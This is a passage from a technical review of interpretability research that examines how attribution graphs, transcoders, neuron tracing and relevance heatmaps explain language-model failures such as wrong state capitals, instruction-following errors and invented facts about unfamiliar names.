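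A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates. The last step in building the graph is to group nodes with the same role into supernodes. In a prompt about the made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. All three mattered only because the word starts with a D, so they became one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues group nodes by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried covered all the cases they needed. Grouping hides the differences between a supernode's members, and another analyst might group the nodes differently.

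*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for this method, presents a Dallas graph for Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. The graph has supernodes, or groups of features, for "capital" and "state" at those two words, and a "Texas" supernode of six features at "Dallas". At the last word, "is", where the model chooses its next token, another supernode promotes capital cities. The Texas features are evidence that the model doesn't rely only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

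### Testing the graph

The graph describes the replacement model, so to support a claim about the original model, researchers must intervene in that model. They multiply a supernode's activity by some factor, hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the later layers run normally.

If the graph has an edge from Dallas to Texas, suppressing the Dallas features will lower the Texas features almost by definition, because the edge is linear and the experiment keeps the attention weights frozen. The experiment is more informative about later effects, such as whether the probability of "Austin" also falls. Ameisen and colleagues found that predictions of these effects were roughly right a few layers later, but much less reliable many layers later.

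Hanna and colleagues tested the Texas supernode by swapping the state. They traced the same question about Oakland, found features for California, and inserted these into the Dallas prompt while suppressing the ones for Texas. The model's first choice changed from "Austin" (44%) to "Sacramento" (30%), and "Austin" fell to 9%. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to choose the capital.

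They had to make large changes, though, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. Switching a feature off means multiplying it by 0. Ameisen and colleagues needed similarly large changes and suspect that their experiments capture the mechanisms only partly. If so, other parts of the network also represent "Texas", and the graph omits them.

### What a break would look like

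Suppose now that a model gives a wrong answer to the Dallas question. There are at least three places where the chain could have broken, and each should leave a different pattern in the graph:

| Break | Possible output | Pattern in the graph | Intervention that should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the wrong state | "Oklahoma City" | Oklahoma features at "Dallas", with Texas features weak or absent | Strengthen Texas |
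| It recalls the right state but the wrong capital | "Houston" | Strong Texas features that promote "Houston" more than "Austin" | Suppress the features that promote "Houston" |
| It recalls the right state but doesn't go on to the capital | "Texas" | Strong Texas features, with the features that promote capitals weak or absent | Strengthen "say a capital" |

The right-hand column matters because a wrong answer can suggest the wrong cause. The model might say "Houston" because it identified the right state but confused two of its cities, or because it produced a large city near Dallas without using the state. Strengthening the model's representation of Texas would have different effects in the two cases.

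Researchers have produced two of these breaks on purpose. The swap to California imitates the first. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) imitated the third in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using 50 questions about state capitals. They rescaled a single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and for more than half of the questions this could change the top answer from the capital to the name of the state.

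Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar case in arithmetic. For "36+59=", Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, and the 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9. The pattern did not hold when they suppressed the features for a final 9, because the model answered 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict.

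For a failure that occurred naturally, one would trace the difference between the logits of "Houston" and "Austin", which the circuit-tracer library allows.

The graph contains only active features, so it can't show the cause of some failures. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. If Haiku invents facts about someone it doesn't know, one of the declining features may have been inactive when it should have been active. Ameisen and colleagues could find such features only by comparing two prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about a fictional "Michael Batkin". To do the same for an unexplained failure, an analyst has to guess what is missing.

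### Which models can people trace?

Training a transcoder takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on an H100, a graphics processor for data centres, would take about 210 hours for Gemma-2 2B with 2 million features, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version with 5 million features. Once a transcoder is trained, anyone can use it for any number of prompts.

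The circuit-tracer library supports models with up to 14 billion parameters, up from 2 billion in earlier open-source work of this kind. When Hanna and colleagues published it in November 2025, per-layer transcoders were available for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and the Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Cross-layer transcoders were available only for Gemma-2 2B and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. So for most supported models, users have only per-layer transcoders, which produce longer graphs and larger gaps. Gemma-2 2B needs a graphics processor with about 15 GB of memory, and larger models need up to 40 GB. Users can also run two of the models on the website Neuronpedia without programming.

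Prompt length limits circuit tracing more than model size does. The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, and the table of edges grows with the square of that length. At 100 features per token, a 12,000-token prompt from a failed agent run would produce a graph with 1.2 million nodes and more than a trillion possible edges. The library lets users cap the number of nodes, but they then have to decide what to leave out before the analysis.

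### Tracing neurons instead

In this method, a transcoder supplies units that people can read and makes contributions add up across the non-linear part of the MLP layer. Arora and colleagues point out that the graph can be built from neurons without a transcoder. The output of an MLP layer is already a sum over neurons, each contributing its activity times a fixed vector. RelP, the set of backward rules that treats the non-linear factors as constants, makes contributions add up across the non-linear part. There is nothing to train or reconstruct, so the graph has no error nodes.

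Researchers commonly thought that a behaviour involves far too many neurons for them to be good units. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to earlier comparisons, which used the MLP layer's *output* vector, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller. Earlier work had also relied on integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over several points between two inputs and is noisy in deep models. Integrated gradients took Arora and colleagues ten backward passes, compared with one for RelP.

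They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like" and not "likes". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the units by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the top ones as the circuit. On 40 new pairs, they then replaced the activity of every unit outside the circuit with its average over the dataset. If $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, the score is

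$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}$$

A score of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the model's full preference for the right verb, so this score tests sufficiency. A second score measures the same preference after replacing the circuit's activations with their averages and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This score tests comprehensiveness and should be close to 0.

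With about 200 neurons, both scores were nearly perfect. Neurons did as well as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are dictionaries that reconstruct a layer's activity rather than imitate its computation. Neurons also did well when Arora and colleagues ranked them from single sentences without a matching partner, which real failures usually lack.

This is solid evidence on sparsity for a simple grammatical task, but it doesn't show that neurons are as good as cross-layer features. Ameisen and colleagues also evaluated neurons and found that they did much worse than both kinds of transcoder on every measure. Arora and colleagues object that this baseline only set weakly active neurons to zero and didn't apply the same tracing method to neurons. But they didn't test cross-layer transcoders on their own benchmark, so neither paper includes a direct comparison. The connections between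 neurons are also much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Keeping a little over 80% of the effect took about 100,000 edges, far more than anyone could read.

Tracing neurons on the Dallas question showed similar steps. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 257 neurons passed the threshold for the graph. Arora and colleagues picked 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model in earlier work, were especially meaningful. They sorted these neurons into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", and scaled each group up or down. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", mostly as expected from the group's label. For instance, suppressing "Texas" produced the capitals of other states.

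The agreement with Anthropic's graph is striking given the different model and units, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysts already knew which groups to look for and left out more than 90% of the neurons. Some neurons also fit their group's description only loosely. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words that end in "un".

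### Do neurons have one meaning?

Neurons can replace features only if people can say what a neuron does. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the American start-up Goodfire, published an essay arguing that they mostly can. In his view, neurons seemed to mix unrelated things because researchers had poor tools and didn't look for the common element. His main example is a neuron in an old image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now describes it as a V-shape detector because it also responds to fox faces but not to round objects.

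Some neurons in language models are harder to sum up in a word. One responds to "iy", and also to "diy" and "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this "recursive generalization", where a neuron starts with one meaning and then develops related offshoots, which he counts as part of the same meaning.

According to the Hindustan Times, he used current AI tools to study a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. The newsletter thezvi quotes a preliminary estimate from the essay that, in the newer Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

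According to the newsletter, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable. They describe different models, and the second counts "poles" (the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activity) rather than neurons. A neuron with small offshoots also counts as having one main job. The detailed technical paper has not been published yet, so other researchers can't check how the audit set these criteria.

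Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks they are too generous. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of the examples still look mixed to him. He also objects that even if one can make sense of some of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that it does nothing else. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might have a quite different and dangerous role when a neuron for socks is also active.

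Explaining one failure requires correct labels for the few dozen units that mattered, not a guarantee about the whole network. An intervention can check whether those units mattered. Nanda's point still applies on a smaller scale. In a failure, the model did something it shouldn't have, so this may be just the case where a neuron was active because of an offshoot. A label for the neuron's main meaning would then be accurate in general but wrong for this prompt.

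### What frozen attention hides

The largest problem with these graphs is that they don't show why a head attended to one position and not another. Both the neuron and transcoder versions have this problem because they treat attention weights as constants.

Sometimes the graph omits the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completed with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting step, in which an attention head looks for what followed "Aunt" the last time.

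In another prompt, Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C). According to the graph, it answered "B" because of a feature that is active on text after "(B)", but the graph doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues manually found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these were crucial. If Haiku had wrongly answered "A", the graph would presumably have been just as unhelpful in explaining the error.

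The gap can also make one kind of failure look like another. Suppose the prompt is "Our Oakland office asks: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answers "Sacramento". The graph would show a path from Oakland to California to Sacramento. Each step in that path is correct, but an attention head at the end of the prompt took its information from "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". The graph doesn't explain why, so the model appears to have recalled the wrong state.

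One remedy is to trace the attention weights as well. A head determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ by multiplying a "query" computed from the vector at $i$ with a "key" computed from the vector at $j$. If both vectors are sums of features, with activities $a_m$ and $b_n$ and output vectors $\mathbf{d}_m$ and $\mathbf{d}_n$, the score before the softmax is (apart from scaling)

$$\mathbf{x}_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\,\mathbf{x}_j = \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n\,\big(\mathbf{d}_m^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\,\mathbf{d}_n\big)$$

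Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at each position. For "Aunt Sally", a large term would pair "the current word is Aunt" at the end of the text with "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". This pair would supply the missing explanation of why the head attends to "Sally". In the Oakland example, one would compare the terms for "Oakland" with those for "Dallas", because the softmax makes the two positions compete for the head's attention.

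The drawback is the number of pairs. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 terms for each pair of positions. Ameisen and colleagues add that the relevant behaviour may be spread over several heads, so the terms for any one head could mislead. They left this kind of tracing to future work. Hanna and colleagues mention a later attempt by Kamath and colleagues (2025), who add dictionaries for the attention layers or the residual stream. Hanna's group hopes to include attribution from attention weights in its library.

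A more ambitious remedy would be a complete replacement model, which also uses sparse units in place of the attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest this to make the pairs fewer and easier to interpret. Such units could combine the work of several heads, so the graph would have a readable node for "fetch the state of the city in question" where it now has a constant. But the units would have to be trained and would add their own reconstruction errors.

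## How many failures on ordinary benchmarks can attribution explain?

Researchers picked the short Dallas and "Aunt Sally" prompts because they expected the model's computation on them to be readable, but a developer can't pick failures that way. To test attribution on failures that nobody designed, Tan and colleagues ran small open models from the Qwen3 family on four public benchmarks and collected 926 wrong outputs. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a ban on commas. GAIA2 has the model act as an agent with simulated messages, calendars and files. MATH consists of mathematics problems, and EvalPlus requires the model to write short programs.

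| Benchmark | Model that failed | Failures | Average input (tokens) | Failures fit for analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 54 | 55 (20.8%) |
| GAIA2 | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 12,374 | 51 (17.0%) |
| MATH | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 116 | 37 (40.7%) |
| EvalPlus | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 169 | 53 (19.6%) |
| Total | | 926 | | 196 (21.2%) |

The percentages for each benchmark are published figures, and the counts in the last column are calculated from them. Nearly four out of five failures were therefore excluded before anyone looked at a heatmap.

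### How 926 failures became 196

Contrastive attribution needs a target token (the first wrong one) and a contrast token (a correct alternative). To find the target token for each failure, Tan and colleagues gave four language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) the prompt and the output with its tokens numbered, and had each pick the first token that was wrong or led to the mistake. When at least two models picked the same token, human annotators checked it.

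On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models named exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases. Counting choices up to three tokens apart as agreement raises the range to 87% to 89%, and annotators approved 86% to 97% of those. This is far better than chance, but three tokens is a large gap for a method that explains a single choice. In a program, it can separate a function's name from its argument, and the alternatives to the name differ from the alternatives to the argument.

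They looked for a contrast token first among the failing model's ten highest-ranked tokens at that position, then among those of a larger Qwen3 model, and finally chose one by hand. Replacing the wrong token with the contrast token also had to return the output to a correct path. No suitable contrast token was found for 67% of failures on IFEval, 68% on GAIA2, and about 37% on each of the other two benchmarks. Another 43% of EvalPlus failures were excluded because no first wrong token could be found.

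The published numbers are not fully consistent. On IFEval, the exclusions at each stage add up to 86.5%, which leaves 13.5% of the failures, not the reported 20.8%. On MATH they leave 35.6%, not 40.7%. An appendix also refers to "all 57 clean failure traces" from IFEval (21), EvalPlus (19) and MATH (17), although the table implies 145 for these three benchmarks. The 57 are probably a first batch, since two annotators first labelled 21 failures from IFEval and 19 from EvalPlus, and later another 34 from EvalPlus, which makes the 53 that the table implies for EvalPlus.

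The rescue rule matters more than these discrepancies because it selects for failures that changing one token can fix. If a model can't do a certain step of algebra, changing one token won't help, since the model will go wrong again a few words later, so the rule excludes that failure from the analysis. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, restarted failed solutions several times from the last valid part. For some failures, at least one restart reached the correct answer. For others none did, and the rule would admit few of these.

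A failure may not hinge on a single token. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) sampled 64 continuations from each token of 100 wrong solutions by Llama3-8B, and found in every solution a "critical" token after which no continuation succeeded. This doesn't show that one token caused each failure, because any solution that ends in the wrong answer must pass such a point, at the latest when it gives the answer. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for tokens at which the chance of success drops sharply. Of 358 mathematical solutions with at least one such drop, 47% had several. One example had two, and neither was at the token with the visible arithmetic mistake. In cases like these, the first wrong token may not be where the failure was decided. Whether attribution can explain a failure spread over many steps is a separate question.

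Tan and colleagues also simplified the sample in two ways. They dropped cases where the model only slightly preferred the wrong token, which removed 13% of the MATH failures. They also turned off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, on every benchmark except GAIA2. When they turned it back on for 21 IFEval failures, 16 kept the same labels. In four others the model took a different route and went wrong at a different token, and in the last one it never stopped writing.

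### Heatmap, graph or neither

Two members of the team sorted the remaining failures into three groups: those that the heatmap of the input explained, those that only the graph of hidden states explained, and those that neither explained. The heatmap explained most of the failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but a large share of those on MATH stayed unexplained even with the graph.

Counts in the appendices give a rough idea of the sizes. Annotators assigned a failure pattern only where the heatmap or the graph had explained the failure, so the number of failures with a pattern shows how many they considered explained:

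| Benchmark | Failures labelled | Explained by heatmap or graph |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| EvalPlus | 53 | 36 (68%) |
| MATH | 16 | 5 (31%) |

If these shares hold for all the usable failures, attribution would explain about 95 of the 626 original failures on the three benchmarks, or 15%. On GAIA2 the share can't exceed 17%, because only 17% of the failures were usable. The 15% estimate rests on small batches, mostly labelled before the annotators had agreed on definitions. But even if attribution explained every usable failure, it would cover only 23% of the original failures on the three benchmarks.

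The graph seems to have added little. Of the 57 failures in the first batch, the heatmap alone explained 34. The table above has 35 explained failures from nearly the same batch (all of IFEval and MATH, and 12 from EvalPlus), so almost none of them needed the graph. The two counts may come from different rounds of labelling, so the number that needed the graph could be a little higher.

Attribution does worst on mathematics, and one failure illustrates why. Qwen3-0.6B had written that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4 and then added a "0", but the next digit should be "1" because the value is 1.415. A heatmap could at best show that the digit depended on 1.0175 and 20, which anyone would expect. The mistake happened in the calculation that led from those numbers to the digit. The graph can't show that calculation either, because each node adds up everything a hidden state contributes. Tan and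 colleagues think such cases need a graph of individual neurons, which they left for future work.

In another MATH failure, almost all the relevance in the graph led back to the first token, a special marker without content. The researchers concluded that the model had a built-in preference for the wrong token. This is reasonable because the first position can't receive information from later ones, so its vectors are the same for every prompt that starts with that marker. But it doesn't explain what the preference is or how the model acquired it.

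Tan and colleagues also looked for types of failure in the 23 graphs they drew for cases the heatmap had not explained. They sorted the graphs by how relevance built up from layer to layer, but the resulting groups were unrelated to where the relevance came from. The largest changes mostly fell between layers 20 and 26 of 28, so they suggest that attempts to repair a model should target its last six to eight layers. They did not try such a repair, and they drew no graphs of the same model's correct answers, which might well look the same.

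### The comma and the double bracket

When the heatmap or graph explained a failure, annotators assigned the failure one of three patterns: too little weight on relevant tokens, too much weight on irrelevant tokens, or both. Too little weight on relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Of 20 IFEval failures, 14 had this pattern, one had too much weight on irrelevant tokens, and five had both. Too much weight on irrelevant tokens was more common in code and agent tasks.

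The main example of too little weight comes from IFEval. A user asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B starts with "In the land of thy golden halls" and adds a comma. The attribution contrasts this comma with the token " and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have negative relevance, meaning that it favours " and" over the comma. It clearly did in Qwen3-4B, which preferred " and", but it didn't in Qwen3-0.6B.

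Tan and colleagues use the same case in an appendix to show that their method works. A plain gradient method puts the most relevance on words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean", whereas both LRP methods put more on "not allowed" and "commas". So the instruction has too little weight in one account and stands out in the other. Both accounts can be true if the relevance of "commas" was large but positive. In that case, reading "commas" made the small model more likely to write one, and a developer should avoid the word (for example by asking for short sentences joined with "and") instead of repeating the ban in capitals. Calling the instruction "underweighted" doesn't distinguish this from the model overlooking the word, which would call for the opposite edit.

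The example of too much weight on irrelevant tokens is a function that should return the even digits between two numbers, regardless of which is larger. The small model began its loop with `range(a` instead of `range(min`. The heatmap shows high relevance on "(a" in the first line of the function for this model, and much less for Qwen3-8B. But "(a" is relevant to the task, because a correct program needs that variable too, and it seems irrelevant only to someone who already knows that the solution starts with `min`.

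The best case for the graph is a prompt that asks for two names for a new tonic, in double angle brackets. The next paragraph of the prompt begins "First repeat the request above" and tells the model to answer afterwards. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly. The annotators judged that it should then have started its answer with `<<`, but it wrote "First". The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for `<<`, which gives odds of about 190 to 1 in favor of the wrong token.

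In the heatmap, "First" has large positive relevance, while `<<` and "brackets" have substantial negative relevance, so it isn't obvious why one side won so clearly. In the graph, the two sides grow at a similar rate in the early layers. At layer 16, the relevance of `<<` jumps from 6.7 to 14.0 in absolute value and overtakes that of "First", with contributions from words like "brackets such as". Later, "First" gains a lot of relevance at layers 18, 20 and 23, `<<` also gains some at layers 22 and 24, and "First" ends with the larger total.

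This is more detailed than the heatmap, but it doesn't explain why the model produced "First". In the transcript, the model was copying the prompt word for word and the next word was "First", so it may simply have failed to stop copying. That would also explain the late-layer contributions from "First" if they come from attention heads that copy text, but Tan and colleagues didn't intervene at those layers to check. Their choice of contrast token is also debatable, because the prompt asks for the keyword "brand" before each bracketed name, and a correct answer might start with that word.

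### Who decides which tokens were relevant?

In each example, a person who knew the right answer decided which words the model should have used. The annotators often disagreed at first. They gave the same label for whether the heatmap, the graph or neither explained a failure in 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. They agreed on the failure pattern in 39%, 40% and 58% of cases, respectively. With three labels to choose from, random guessing would give about 33% agreement.

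They then discussed the definitions and labelled a new batch from EvalPlus. This time they agreed on 88% of the outcomes (34 cases) and 83% of the patterns (24 cases). The improvement shows that two people can learn to apply the same definitions to heatmaps of code, but not that the definitions identify real causes. There are no agreement figures for the other three benchmarks. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the labelling, because Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, the study's published code, doesn't include the prompts or the model outputs.

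Tan and colleagues chose only failures where the wrong token was well ahead, so whatever favoured the right token must have been too weak to win. In that sense, the most common pattern, "relevant tokens had too little weight", is true of nearly every failure in the sample, whatever the heatmaps show. To make it a finding, the study would need to measure how much relevance the same words have when the model succeeds, such as whether "commas" has strongly negative relevance on prompts where Qwen3-0.6B does avoid commas. The study compares the small model with larger ones but doesn't compare its failures with its own successes.

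Too much weight on an irrelevant word is easier to recognise, but the attribution method may be at fault rather than the model. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* tested seven popular attribution methods using needle-in-a-haystack-style tests, which hide a relevant passage in unrelated text. The methods consistently gave the unrelated text a noticeable share of the credit, and that share grew as the input got longer. GAIA2 has by far the longest inputs in Tan and colleagues' study and is one of the two benchmarks where they most often found too much weight on irrelevant tokens.

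### What the masking test adds

The masking test described earlier doesn't rely on human judgement about relevance. With AttnLRP, masking fewer than two tokens on average was enough to change the model's first choice. Tan and colleagues therefore suggest that developers use heatmaps to find which part of a prompt to rewrite.

This is their best evidence that the heatmaps track causes. A plain gradient needed about twice as many masked tokens, so the order of masking mattered. The two LRP methods also put a little over half of the relevance on the top ten content tokens, compared with 44% for the gradient. This concentration alone is weak evidence, since a method can concentrate relevance on the wrong word.

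But the test counts a failure as fixed when *any* other token becomes the top prediction. In the earlier Sydney example, "Melbourne" would count as a fix. The input also includes what the model has already written. If the most relevant token in the comma case were "halls", masking it would probably change the next token whatever the cause of the failure, and wouldn't show the user how to rewrite the prompt.

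The study also has no control with randomly chosen tokens. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) includes one for a different method, which looks for critical tokens in the early steps of a model's reasoning. On 100 failed mathematics problems, replacing those tokens improved accuracy significantly more than replacing random ones. This test is stricter because it has a baseline and scores the final answer.

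### Do larger models fail less for the right reasons?

Tan and colleagues also used attribution to test whether better models overcome a failure by using the right information. They took Qwen3-0.6B's failures on IFEval and ran the 1.7B and 4B models on the same text, including the small model's unfinished answer. In most cases, the wrong token's logit minus the correct token's was lower in the larger models, and it was often negative, meaning they preferred the correct token. Total relevance also fell, and they see this as evidence that scaling leads to "genuine improvements".

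The fall in total relevance adds little evidence beyond the fall in the logit difference. Relevance scores are shares of that difference, so if it goes from +2 to −2, their total should change in roughly the same way. With AttnLRP the two needn't match exactly, because the method doesn't conserve relevance.

Part of the fall in the logit difference is also due to how the failures were chosen. A second 0.6B model trained from a different random start would be no better overall, but it would fail on somewhat different prompts, so it would look better on average on the prompts the first model failed. Larger models probably do follow instructions better, but a fair measure of the improvement would need to include prompts on which the small model succeeded.

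Tan and colleagues split each input into the instruction ("no commas"), the query (the itinerary) and the answer so far. This split could be more informative than the total, because a fall from +2 to −2 could come entirely from the instruction or entirely from the answer so far, and only the first would suggest that the larger model attends more to the ban. In the 0.6B model, the instruction had no negative relevance on average, so it did not favour the correct token. In the larger models it clearly did, as one would hope.

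However, the contributions of the query and the answer so far also moved towards the correct token. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models attend more to the task and rely less on continuing the text. It could equally mean that larger models give "and" a higher probability after "In the land of thy golden halls", whether or not commas are banned. They also found that the contributions of all three segments were negative in the corrected cases and barely changed across model sizes in the uncorrected ones. The labels nearly guarantee this, since a case counts as corrected when the logit difference turns negative.

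Deleting the ban and running the 4B model again would test this directly. If it then writes a comma, the instruction made the difference. If it still writes "and", the larger model avoided the failure for another reason.

Tan and colleagues' comparison of attribution graphs across model sizes is less convincing. They report that relevance shifts towards the correct answer as models grow, but in their example from MATH the average total goes from 0.69 in the 0.6B model to −1.29, then 0.17, then −0.04 in the 8B model. They divide each total into contributions from the first token, other tokens and the last position. By definition these should add up to the total, but for the 0.6B model they add up to 0.22 rather than 0.69.

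In the last experiment, Tan and colleagues followed the open model Olmo-3-7B-Think through training, using its published checkpoints (copies saved during training). They collected IFEval failures from an early checkpoint, 1,000 steps into supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and traced the same token pairs through about eleven later ones. Some of these came after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and others after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

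The logit difference fell steadily, and total relevance again fell with it. Relevance from the query and the answer so far dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and again between 8,000 and 10,000, while relevance from the instruction declined more evenly. DPO pushed all three further towards the correct token, and reinforcement learning changed them only modestly. If the pattern is real, the model first became less likely to continue its text in the old way and only gradually made more use of the instruction. But the sharpest drop comes immediately after the checkpoint at which the failures were selected, where the selection effect would also produce a drop.

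## What has been found inside particular kinds of failure?

Researchers who study one kind of failure can learn more about each case than they could from a benchmark survey. They can write many versions of the same prompt, find the internal units involved, and intervene on those units to see whether the failure goes away.

### Invented facts about familiar names

A base model, which has only learned to continue text, will complete almost anything. Used this way, Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although Batkin is fictional. As a chat assistant, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to find out why the assistant declines to guess, and why it still sometimes invents facts.

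In the graph for the Batkin question, features for sports push towards the name of a sport, while "can't answer" features push towards an apology. The "can't answer" features get input from features that are active on any chat-style prompt, so refusing appears to be Haiku's default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features further. For Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress them, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

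The same competition could explain a failure that researchers didn't cause by intervening on the network. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who didn't write it. It declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Lindsey and colleagues propose that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to activate the "known answer" features, which suppressed the refusal even though Haiku lacked the answer.

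They tested this by activating and suppressing the "known answer" features. Activating them made Haiku pick a seemingly random sport for Batkin and invent an answer about Batson. Suppressing them in the Karpathy prompt eventually produced a refusal. This last result matters most because suppression removed a failure that had occurred naturally.

Some results fit this account less well. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make Haiku refuse the Jordan question. As in the Dallas experiments, the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism. The account explains why Haiku answered, but not why it chose that particular paper.

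An earlier study of Gemma 2, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), supports the idea that recognising a name affects whether a model answers. It found directions in the model's internal activity that separate known from unknown names. Steering along them made the chat model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. The directions came from dictionaries trained on the base model, so chat training had probably repurposed an existing recognition mechanism.

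A self-published test, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, is less convincing as a replication. It took the 4,697 transcoder features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt. When they were added at twice their normal strength, "basketball" became the top answer, and its probability rose from 3.4% to 12.5%. But these features presumably include ones for Jordan himself and for basketball, so the test may have transferred the answer itself and not just a signal that the name is familiar. Ablating them in the Jordan prompt did no more damage than ablating the same number of random features. The base model also doesn't tend to refuse, so the test can't show whether familiarity suppresses refusal.

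### Is refusal the default in other models?

The most direct challenge comes from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), which tested the open model Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions, some about events after its training data ended. The model answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. It got 156 of the 296 questions about earlier events wrong but refused none of them, even those about obscure facts such as the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and refuses only when triggered, apparently by a recent date.

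If so, these inventions can't come from a familiar name suppressing a default refusal. Kazei also searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for one that marked invented answers in general and found none. This is weak evidence that no such feature exists, because the dictionary covered a single layer and captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that becomes active just before the model invents a number or a time while answering from supplied documents. Steering that feature changed the output.

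Kazei found a refusal feature in Qwen. On 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, steering toward refusal always made the answer start with a word that typically opens a refusal, such as "As" in "As of my knowledge cutoff". But only about a third of the full answers were refusals. Forcing the model to start with such a word, without changing its internals, produced refusals at about the same rate. So the feature controls how the answer begins, and the rest follows from the text already written. Steering away from refusal turned 77% of refused questions into wrong answers, which agrees with the Haiku experiments.

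A model's default may depend on its later training. Llama 3.2 3B's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and it refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it couldn't answer correctly. Kazei therefore groups it with Haiku, but mostly on the basis of behaviour, because only 12 invented answers were left to steer, too few for a clear result.

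Even a model that often refuses to answer questions about unfamiliar names may invent answers more often for some kinds of facts than for others. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four chat models about made-up things, such as which constellation the star "Bolo-03459" belongs to (one answer was Scorpius). The models invented answers more often for relations where a single linear formula maps the model's representation of a subject to its representation of the answer (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). Such a formula yields a plausible answer for any name, known or not.

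Fame doesn't always increase the risk either. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models that had to choose between two scientists were wrong less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. This only partly challenges the link between fame and error, because choosing between two names is different from deciding whether to answer. The paper attributes the errors to learned associations between people and their fields, awards or institutions. Such associations could account for the unexplained part of the Karpathy case, since he works on deep learning and the paper Haiku named is famous in that field.

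The familiar-name account also does not cover failures where the model has the right fact. *HACK* (2025) produced such failures by adding typos to the prompt or instructing the model to adopt a persona. Recognising the name would not have been a mistake in these cases, so something else must have kept the fact from reaching the output.

### Wrong digits in arithmetic

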